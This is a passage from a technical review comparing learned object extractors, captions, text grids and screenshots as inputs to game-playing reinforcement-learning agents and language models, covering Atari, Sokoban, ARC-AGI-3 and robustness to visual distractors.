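Delfosse and colleagues simulated such errors with a version of SCoBots that chooses its actions with a neural network. During training, they hid objects with a probability of 5% and randomly shifted positions with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. The agents learned about as well as with perfect lists in every game except Kangaroo. By the calculation above, a 5% miss rate would leave only 60% of ten-object lists complete, so an agent can often play well from incomplete lists. But the simulated errors did not depend on what was on the screen. If they were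 independent from frame to frame, an object would be missing from two frames in a row only 0.25% of the time.

### How accurately learned extractors find Atari objects

The memory-based lists in the Atari experiments come from *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023), a tool that supplies objects without a learned detector. It either reads them from the console's memory or finds them on the screen using known colours and positions. Reading the memory is about 50 times faster on average, which helps explain why researchers train agents on supplied lists.

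The paper compares the memory method with two learned extractors using the F1 score, 2PR / (P + R). P is the share of detections that are correct and R is the share of real objects found. The scores are percentages:

| Game | Memory | SPACE | SPOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 90.1 | 24.5 | 70.5 |
| Carnival | 93.7 | 48.6 | 90.6 |
| MsPacman | 87.4 | 0.4 | 90.5 |
| Pong | 94.3 | 10.7 | 87.4 |
| Riverraid | 95.7 | 45.0 | 76.6 |
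| Space Invaders | 96.9 | 87.5 | 85.2 |
| Tennis | 99.3 | 3.6 | 40.2 |
| Average | 93.9 | 31.5 | 77.3 |

The memory method's score measures its agreement with the colour-based method. The score is below 100 partly because the memory method also lists objects that are blinking or hidden behind others, so not all of the disagreement is error.

SPACE learns without labels by reconstructing the image, with separate parts for objects and background. Its very low scores in Pong and Tennis fit the problem with reconstruction described earlier, since a ball of a few pixels adds little to the total error.

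*Boosting Object Representation Learning via Motion and Object Continuity* (Delfosse, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) introduced SPOC, which adds two training signals to SPACE. The first uses movement between frames to show the network where objects are. The second trains it to represent an object similarly in consecutive frames and differently from other objects. Across eight Atari games, the average F-score rose from 38% to 85%. These averages differ from those in *OCAtari* by more than the extra game can explain, so the two papers probably measured accuracy differently.

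The second signal is meant to correct a different fault. In Space Invaders, SPACE located the objects well, but its descriptions of them didn't cleanly separate their types. A detector can therefore locate objects correctly and still give the policy poor information about what they are.

Movement helps identify objects in these games, but it may be unreliable if the background also moves. Grandien and colleagues used the most common picture among 100 frames as the background, checked it by hand, and treated any difference from it as movement. If Zhang and colleagues' driving videos played behind the game, much of the background would differ from that picture, which would train the extractor to report parts of the video as objects.

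The colour-based method in *OCAtari* has a similar weakness. It finds Pong's paddles by their fixed colours and uses position to tell the opponent's paddle from the score, which has the same colour. Unlike the memory-based lists in the HackAtari tests, it would probably miss a recoloured object unless its settings were changed.

### Playing from a learned extractor

Grandien and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of extracted and supplied lists. They trained SPACE with both extra signals on images from random play, then trained PPO agents on its output or on objects from memory. The agents received either every relation between the objects or a selection made by people, and their networks had one or two hidden layers. The last column gives the share of skill above random play that agents lost with the learned extractor:

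| Game | Relations | Layers | Memory | Learned extractor | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | All | 2 | 17.4 | 16.8 | 2% |
| Pong | All | 1 | 17.0 | 5.4 | 31% |
| Pong | Selected | 2 | 19.0 | 16.8 | 6% |
| Pong | Selected | 1 | 14.6 | −1.0 | 44% |
| Boxing | All | 2 | 93.0 | 65.0 | 30% |
| Boxing | All | 1 | 97.0 | 56.8 | 41% |
| Boxing | Selected | 2 | 78.8 | 39.8 | 50% |
| Boxing | Selected | 1 | 47.4 | 38.4 | 19% |

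PPO agents using pixels scored 16.4 in Pong and 90.3 in Boxing. Agents using the learned extractor matched the pixel agents in Pong, but even the best was 25 points behind in Boxing. Grandien and colleagues describe accumulated errors as a possible drawback of building an agent from separate parts. Converting the networks into readable rules also lowered the best scores with the learned extractor, to 14.4 in Pong and 51.8 in Boxing.

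Performance fell more in Boxing than in Pong, even though the extractor found objects more accurately in Boxing and often missed the ball in Pong. This may be because the detection score counts any detection close enough to the object's centre as correct, while landing a punch may depend on small differences in distance.

In Skiing, the extractor correctly identified only about four out of five objects and labelled many trees as the player. The researchers didn't train agents on that game, because its delayed reward makes it hard to learn even with good input.

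These results are for plain games and relied on considerable help from the researchers, who specified how many types of object each game has and discarded detections outside the area of play, including the scores and the clock. They trained only one agent per condition, so the table doesn't show how much the losses would vary between training runs.

### Captions instead of object lists

Rahman and Xue (2024), in *Natural Language-based State Representation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether descriptions of images help an agent cope with new colours. They presented an earlier version at a 2023 NeurIPS workshop and published the later one in the Findings of NAACL, a language-processing conference.

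Their method uses three pretrained models. LLaVA, which accepts both images and text, describes the screen. A language model such as LLaMA then rewrites the description and can leave out colour if instructed. A sentence encoder turns the text into a list of numbers, which a PPO agent uses to choose its actions. This method is meant to work from the image alone, whereas Schwartz and colleagues needed the Doom engine's labels to produce their sentences.

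Rahman and Xue used only one task, FrozenLake, in which an agent crosses a grid of ice to reach a goal without falling into a hole. They trained one set of agents on images of sky-blue ice and another on text descriptions of it, and both sets reached the maximum score of 1.0. When the ice's appearance was changed, the text agents maintained their performance without further training, while the image agents failed. The paper shows the test scores only as curves from three training runs, so it gives no exact figure for the relative drop.

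It's unclear whether this was a test of extracted symbols. In the method section, LLaVA describes each image, but in the implementation section, the environment provides the description. The paper is inconsistent about whether the text agents also received the images. It reports no accuracy figures for the captions, so readers can't tell how often LLaVA was wrong or whether its errors changed with the ice.

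Even if LLaVA wrote every description, the task is an easy one for it. On a fixed map, the right move depends only on which square the agent occupies, so the policy could learn from any text that identified the square consistently, even if it always called the holes puddles. An instruction to remove colour would also reveal to the system in advance which feature was going to change. The result supports filtering out a known distractor in a small game, but it's weak evidence about unexpected distractors or crowded scenes.

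### Extractors under distractors

Let J_t be the score with supplied symbols and J_d(n) the score with extracted symbols when the nuisance is n. If n₀ is the plain screen, the total cost of using an extractor is

J_t − J_d(n) = [J_t − J_d(n₀)] + [J_d(n₀) − J_d(n)].

Grandien and colleagues measured how much performance an agent loses on a plain screen when a model extracts its inputs from the image. To show that extracted symbols resist distractors, researchers would also have to measure the further loss when distractors are added, and compare it with the loss distractors cause for a pixel policy in the same game.

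Few published studies, even from 2025 and 2026, give game-playing agents text or object lists that a model extracted from images. *Gym-V* (2026), a collection of visual tasks, compared agents given only images with agents also given captions. The captions improved learning in two puzzles and two games, Minesweeper and FrozenLake. In a puzzle about finding the longest path, the image-only agent made little progress, while the captioned one came close to the best possible score. The comparison shows how much a useful description can add, but it didn't vary the amount of distraction.

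*Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) provides closer evidence, from robotics. It adds a module that picks out the relevant objects before the robot's policy chooses an action. The researchers changed the background behind a single target object and report that the module made the robot more robust. They ran 50 trials per model and background. The margin of error is about ±11 percentage points at a success rate of 80%, so the test could miss small differences.

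In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a vision-language model identifies the object to handle and its location for the robot's policy. Without retraining, the policy's success rate fell by only 1.6 percentage points with changes in lighting, 1.1 with changes in background and 0.5 with changes in sensor noise. The losses from background and noise were the smallest of any method compared. The researchers attribute the robustness to the way the policy uses the model's output, not to the model itself. However, the location is given as a map over parts of the image, not as an object list or a sentence, and the robot handles a few objects rather than playing a game with many moving enemies on screen.

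### The case for a separate extractor

A pixel policy usually learns to recognise objects from the rewards of one game, while a detector can learn from a much wider range of images. *SegDAC* (2025) uses this advantage in reinforcement learning by having a pretrained model find objects that match a text prompt. The policy receives a separate set of numbers for each object found, and the number of sets can vary, so the system doesn't have to drop extra objects or fill gaps with zeros.

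Researchers can also test a detector before any agent plays. Grandien and colleagues found the confusion between trees and the player in a table of the extractor's errors. In a pixel policy, the same confusion might appear only as a low score, and researchers couldn't tell from that whether the agent had misread the screen or chosen badly. Researchers can also replace a separate detector, though the policy may have adapted to the old one's errors. Delfosse and colleagues note that agents perform worse when a learned extractor replaces memory-based lists only at test time, and that training them on the extractor's output gives better results.

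Blüml and colleagues point out two drawbacks of separating the detector from the agent. The detector needs its own training before the agent can start learning, and people often have to specify the object types and properties in advance.

Researchers could test the detector directly by drawing the same game state with many backgrounds and counting how often its object list changes. This test needs no policy, and it would show which objects disappear and which distractors cause the errors. Researchers would still need to test an agent that plays from those lists, because the Boxing extractor's good detection score did not predict how much its agents would lose.

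## Language models playing from images or from text

A general-purpose language model can play a game it was never trained on, and many models accept both images and text. Researchers can therefore give one model the same game as a screenshot and as text, and compare the scores. The difference measures how well the model reads the screen. These comparisons don't test resistance to irrelevant visual features, because they use the game's ordinary images without added distractors. How well a model reads plain screens may not predict how much its score drops when the background moves.

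In most results from 2025 and early 2026, models played better from text than from images, sometimes by a wide margin. Later in 2026, one model scored about equally well from either. It played through an elaborate harness (the software that feeds a model its observations, stores its memory and carries out its actions).

### When the text adds information

The comparison is fair only if the text contains nothing that a player couldn't get from the picture. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Orak*, assembled 12 popular video games and defined a text version of each game's state. Four of these texts can be worked out from the screen:

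| Game | What the text contains |
|---|---|
| 2048 | The number in each cell of a 4 by 4 grid |
| Baba Is You | The coordinates of the tiles, and the rules that the word tiles currently spell out |
| Super Mario | The positions and sizes of obstacles and enemies |
| Street Fighter III | The two fighters, the distance between them, their health and other gauges, and the time left |

In most of the remaining games, the text includes facts from other screens or from earlier play. It lists production queues and research progress in StarCraft II, the player's party and inventory in Pokémon Red, and past searches in Her Story. A model given only the current screenshot would do worse in these games even if it read the image perfectly.

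In the four games in the table, the best possible score from the screenshot is at least as high as the best possible score from the text, for the same reason as with the Doom maps. If a model scores lower from the screenshot, it failed to extract or use information that was there. The text still makes the task easier because it gives the objects' positions. If Mario is at (100, 100) and a brick is at (120, 100), the model can subtract to get the gap between them, whereas with the screenshot it has to locate both objects first.

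After testing 15 models, the researchers concluded that models don't yet benefit enough from visual input. Because this conclusion covers the whole benchmark, it is weaker evidence about reading the screen than a comparison limited to games like these four would be.

### Flappy Bird and Pong

*V-MAGE* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of five arcade-style games in which models normally receive only screenshots and the rules. The game pauses while the model decides, so slow answers don't hurt its score. The model usually sees the last three sampled frames along with its own earlier reasoning and actions.

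To find out how much of the models' poor play came from poor vision, the researchers also supplied a text description of the game's state on two simple levels. In the Flappy Bird level there is no gravity, and the model moves a bird up or down to line it up with gaps between pipes. In the Pong level it controls both paddles and earns a point for every hit, so there is no opponent to follow. The numbers after some of the model names give their size in billions of parameters:

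| Player | Pong, no text | Pong, with text | Flappy Bird, no text | Flappy Bird, with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | over 10 | – | over 10 | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | over 10 | 0.42 | 4.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.20 | 3.89 | 0.57 | 4.55 |
| InternVL2.5 78B | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 2.39 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.35 | 2.17 |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
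| Random play | 0.18 | – | 0.52 | – |

From screenshots alone, GPT-4o scored almost the same as random play in Flappy Bird and Pong. With text, its margin over random play rose from 0.05 to 4.03 in Flappy Bird and from 0.02 to 3.71 in Pong. Its raw score rose eightfold in Flappy Bird and about nineteenfold in Pong, but these ratios mean little when the starting scores are so close to random play.

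Text input helped only the models that could act on it. The 7-billion-parameter model gained almost nothing in Pong and fell below random play in Flappy Bird. Even the larger models stayed well behind people, except for Gemini in Pong. Zheng and colleagues infer that poor vision is a major obstacle, but that the models also struggle to plan and choose actions.

Part of the visual problem was comparing frames. A single picture doesn't show which way a ball is moving, and in separate tests almost none of the models tracked it clearly better than random play. Some models also repeated their earlier descriptions instead of responding to the new picture. In Flappy Bird, Qwen2.5-VL 72B changed its response only about once every 19 turns, compared with once every 1.6 turns for GPT-4o. All six models in the table date from 2024 or early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models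 can see.

### Puzzles drawn in characters

Newer models gave a less uniform result. *VisGym* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) redrew four of its 17 visual tasks as ASCII pictures, which are made of keyboard characters, and compared results on the two versions. The four tasks were a maze, a sliding-block puzzle, fitting pieces into a grid, and correcting an equation made of matchsticks.

GPT-5 did better with ASCII than with images on most of the tasks, and its success rate was often three to four times as high. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that reading the images limited GPT-5 more than planning did. With ASCII, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved on one task, got worse on another and showed no significant change on the other two. Two open-weight models, Qwen3-VL-235B and GLM-4.5V, struggled with both ASCII and images.

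Text input can still pose a visual problem. On the matchstick equation, every model did substantially better from the image than from the ASCII version, the reverse of the usual order. The ASCII version draws each digit as a shape spread over several lines of characters, with irregular spacing. The model has to recognise the digit from its parts, as it would in an image, but in a form that language models are known to read badly.

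Models in the image condition also received written feedback after each move on whether it had worked or had, for instance, hit a wall. When the researchers removed this feedback in four tasks, average performance fell for every model. The models evidently had trouble judging from two pictures whether an action had succeeded.

### Training with captions

Training can change how much a model benefits from text. The captions that improved learning in *Gym-V* were given alongside the image, so the experiment did not test replacing the image with text.

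On the same platform, agents playing Sokoban, where a wrong push can leave a box permanently stuck, largely failed to learn unless the prompt included the rules. Agents that saw only the current picture barely improved, while those that received the last few turns learned effectively. The researchers conclude that captions and rules affected learning more than the choice of training algorithm did.

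Extra text didn't always help. For example, agents earned more reward in Minesweeper without the rules. The researchers suggest that the numbers revealed during play already gave enough guidance, and that the rules may have distracted the model from the picture or made it too cautious. So even if a caption improves play, adding another true statement to the prompt can make it worse, much as irrelevant sentences did in the reasoning problems.

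### Sokoban and MiniGrid in September 2026

*Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested much stronger models, which also played better from text than from images. Each agent consists of a planner, which sets sub-goals, and an actor, which chooses the moves. The agents played 200 levels of Sokoban and 150 of MiniGrid, a family of grid games about finding objects and opening doors. They played each level eight times from screenshots and eight times from text.

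For Sokoban, the text is a map with one character for each tile, such as a wall, a box or a target, so it works like a coarse segmentation map. For MiniGrid, the text describes the visible objects, the doors and the direction the agent is facing.

The researchers also asked each role to report a few facts about the board, such as the number of boxes and what surrounds the player. A report counted as correct only if every item was right. The table shows the planner's accuracy and the success rate when the same model filled both roles, in percent:

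| Model | Correct report, screenshot | Correct report, text | Success, screenshot | Success, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.2 | 98.4 | 86.3 | 95.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.7 | 98.7 | 71.8 | 85.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 67.8 | 69.4 | 23.4 | 42.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28.4 | 71.9 | 12.9 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 14.9 | 26.9 | 8.7 | 20.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.6 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Five of the six models played better from text than from screenshots. Qwen3.6-27B gained the most, about 51 percentage points. The two strongest models already did well from screenshots, so their gains look small, but text cut Opus 5's failures from 13.7% to 4.1% of games and roughly halved GPT-5.6 Sol's. The smallest model gained nothing, as did the 7-billion-parameter model in Flappy Bird.

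The accuracy of the planner's reports doesn't fully explain success. GPT-5.6 Sol won 72% of its games from screenshots although barely half of its planner's reports were entirely correct, presumably because a wrong count often doesn't affect the next move. Kimi K3's success rate rose by 19 points with text, but its planner's accuracy hardly changed. The text gives the positions of all the walls and boxes, which the reports don't cover, so it may have helped Kimi K3 in ways that report accuracy doesn't measure.

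Another experiment ties the gap more directly to reading errors. Li and colleagues kept the screenshots but added a few correct facts about the board from the game's internal state. With GPT-5.6 Sol as planner and GPT-5.6 Terra as actor, success rose from 47.2% to 84.1%. The same pair scored 78.8% with text boards instead of screenshots, so adding facts to the screenshots helped at least as much as replacing them.

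The researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning, showed them at most three frames, and gave them no tool for enlarging part of the board, so the agents had to act on little more than a quick look.

### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a player

Han, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, gave the models far more help. They tested their harness on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle games that don't state their rules or goals, so a player has to discover them by acting and watching what changes. Each frame is a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells, and each game has several levels that introduce new elements.

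The score compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number taken by people playing for the first time. If those people need h actions to complete a level and the agent needs a, the agent's score for that level is

S = min(1.15, (h / a)²).

An agent that takes 40 actions on a level that people finish in 20 scores 0.25 for that level, and one that takes 10 scores the maximum of 1.15. An unfinished level scores zero. A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number. It is capped at the weighted share of levels completed, so it can't exceed 1. The final score is the average over all games, multiplied by 100.

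### From 13.33 to 99.00

The official setup sends each frame to a language model as text, with a number for the colour of every cell. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33 in this form. Han and colleagues replaced the grids with images and then added parts of their harness one at a time:

| Setup | Score | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Official setup with text grids | 13.33 | – |
| Images instead of text grids | 47.32 | 33.99 |
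| Higher limits on actions and time | 51.66 | 4.34 |
| One continuous conversation | 65.82 | 14.16 |
| Two files for notes | 70.05 | 4.23 |
| Stored frames that the model can inspect | 94.10 | 24.05 |
| Exact pixel values | 99.00 | 4.90 |

The official setup ends a game section once the agent has taken five times as many actions as people do, and ends the run after 12 hours. The higher limits allow 2,000 actions and 48 hours per game. The official setup also drops the oldest turns once the history exceeds the model's context window (the amount of text and images it can take in at once), whereas the continuous conversation compresses them. The model uses the note files to record its plans for the current level and what it has learned about the game.

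The largest gain after the switch to images, 24 points, came with the addition of a visual memory. The harness stores every frame in its original form, and the model can retrieve any frame and crop and enlarge part of it. In one game, the model enlarged three small blocks about 13 times to see which side of each carried a purple marker. In another, it retrieved four earlier frames to reconstruct a map after the board had reset. The same step also reduced the frames the model received automatically from up to seven per action to only the last one, so the gain reflects both changes.

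The first gain, from 13.33 to 47.32, is harder to interpret because it may be partly due to a change in how the model was accessed. The organisers ran GPT-5.6 Sol through its programming interface, while Han and colleagues used OpenAI's Codex command-line tool. Han and colleagues matched the model and its reasoning effort but warn that the official score is only an outside reference. The scores from 47.32 onwards are directly comparable with one another.

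Han and colleagues suspect that images helped because they use fewer tokens, the units in which a model processes its input. A text grid uses about 4,000 tokens, while an image of the same frame uses about 308. The official setup keeps 175,000 tokens of history. If every action returned seven frames and the model's own reasoning took up no tokens, that history would hold about 6 actions as text or about 80 as images. If this explanation is right, the model may have no trouble reading the text but lose earlier events from its history too soon.

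### Text and images in the same harness

A more controlled test supports that explanation. Han and colleagues put text grids back into the complete harness and changed nothing else. The score was comparable to the 99.00 achieved with images, but the agent took slightly more actions and used more than twice as many tokens per game (71.9 million, compared with 30.7 million with images).

In the complete harness, the model automatically receives one frame per action instead of seven, and it keeps its notes and stored frames when the conversation is compressed. It therefore forgets less when the text is long. If GPT-5.6 Sol found images much easier to understand than text, images should have kept a clear lead here too.

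However, scores in both conditions were close to the maximum, which could hide a real difference. With images, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 100 on 24 of the 25 games and 75.03 on the other. Several systems that usually read text grids and write programs to model each game's rules scored between 95 and 100. On a harder set of games, scores might again differ between images and text.

The results also come only from the 25 public games. The models were released after these games were published, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that the models' training data may have included them. Prior exposure could have raised the scores from both text and images and pushed them towards the maximum. Han and colleagues suggest testing the models on new games, such as those in the benchmark's private set.

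The last tool in the harness also means that the "image" condition isn't purely visual. It divides a chosen region into cells and returns each cell's colour as numbers, with no reading errors, so the model can rebuild part of the text grid that the image was meant to replace. The harness is therefore supplying symbolic input, though only in a limited form, since the tool doesn't name objects. The score of 94.10 without this tool is better evidence of what the model can do from pictures alone. The text condition was mixed too, because the model still had the tools for inspecting frames.

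Models other than GPT-5.6 Sol also benefited from the harness. Claude Opus 5 scored a perfect 100.00 with it, compared with 40.68 in the official setup, although the run with the harness used a higher reasoning-effort setting. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 Flash scored 66.93 with the harness, substantially above its result in the official setup.

### What the change in ranking implies

GPT-5.6 Sol did about 14 points better from text than from images in Sokoban and MiniGrid, but about equally well from both in ARC-AGI-3. The tests used the same model and came out within months of each other, so better vision in newer models can't explain the difference.

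If the two inputs carry the same information, the gap can be written as

score from text − score from image = M − L,

where M is the number of points the model loses by misreading the image, and L is the number it loses because the text is long or awkwardly laid out. In the Pong level, M was nearly the whole of GPT-4o's potential score. In the matchstick task, L was larger than M for every model. In the official ARC-AGI-3 setup, L may have been large because the grids filled the context window. In the complete harness, both appear to be small.

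Text inputs also differ greatly in how much interpretation they leave to the model. The coordinates in Super Mario amount to an object list, and the Sokoban map labels every tile with its class. The ARC-AGI-3 grid is only the picture in numbers, one per cell, so the model still has to work out which cells belong together and what they do. It is therefore unsurprising that this grid had no clear advantage over an image, whereas the Sokoban map did.

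The evidence therefore supports the claim that text identifying the relevant objects helps a language model that misreads the screen, provided that the model can reason from the text and the text fits in its context. It does not support the broader claim that text is generally better for language models. The size of the benefit must be measured separately for each combination of model, description and harness. A designer who finds a large gap between text and image performance could also try adding a few exact facts to the screenshot, as Li and colleagues did, or letting the model zoom in.

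Image and text inputs that yield equal scores on ordinary screens may not be equally robust. If a game's walls change colour, a Sokoban map that marks each wall with the same character stays the same, but an ARC-AGI-3 grid changes in every recoloured cell, as the image does.

### Redrawing the games in 3D

Han and colleagues redrew the ARC-AGI-3 games in three dimensions but kept the rules the same, which is the closest they come to a nuisance test. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the score fell from 99.00 to 84.12, a relative drop of about 15%, and the number of actions rose from 9,126 to 20,640.

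The drop in score understates the extra difficulty because a game's score can't exceed 100. An agent that needs half as many actions as people on every level could double its actions and still score 100. Over all the games, GPT-5.6 Sol used 53% as many actions as the human reference with the ordinary images and about 120% as many with the 3D images.

Han and colleagues describe the result as evidence of robustness to more complex pictures. The model could still solve many of the games, but the change to 3D also alters visual information the agent needs. Perspective changes the apparent size and position of objects, and one object may hide part of another. As with the changed camera angles in the control tasks, the agent can't succeed just by ignoring the new part of the picture. Reading exact colours may also be less useful when shading or perspective breaks the match between pixels and cells.

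VISTA also played ordinary browser games from screenshots, with no text version of the state. On the 170 tasks in the GameWorld benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 63% of the time on average and did better than a novice human player. Such games often have decorated backgrounds, so this is some evidence that the model can play well despite scenery. But without results from the same games on plain backgrounds, we can't tell how much the scenery lowered its success rate.

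There is still reason to expect irrelevant visual features to hurt performance somewhat. On 39 still-image puzzles about following mazes and connecting lines, the harness raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 41.0% to 63.2%, while people reached 92.3%. A model that loses track of a line in a still picture, even when it can enlarge any part, could also lose track of a game piece against a busy background.

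A direct test would keep a game's rules and starting positions fixed and vary only the background, the colours or the number of useless objects. The same model would play every version from a screenshot, from a grid of colour numbers and from a list of named objects. Researchers would record the number of actions as well as the score, since a capped score can hide a drop in performance. They couldn't treat the distractors as strictly unseen, because a general-purpose model's training data already includes many backgrounds and colour schemes. They could still measure how much each change lowers performance, and whether the tools for zooming in and reading pixels reduce that drop.
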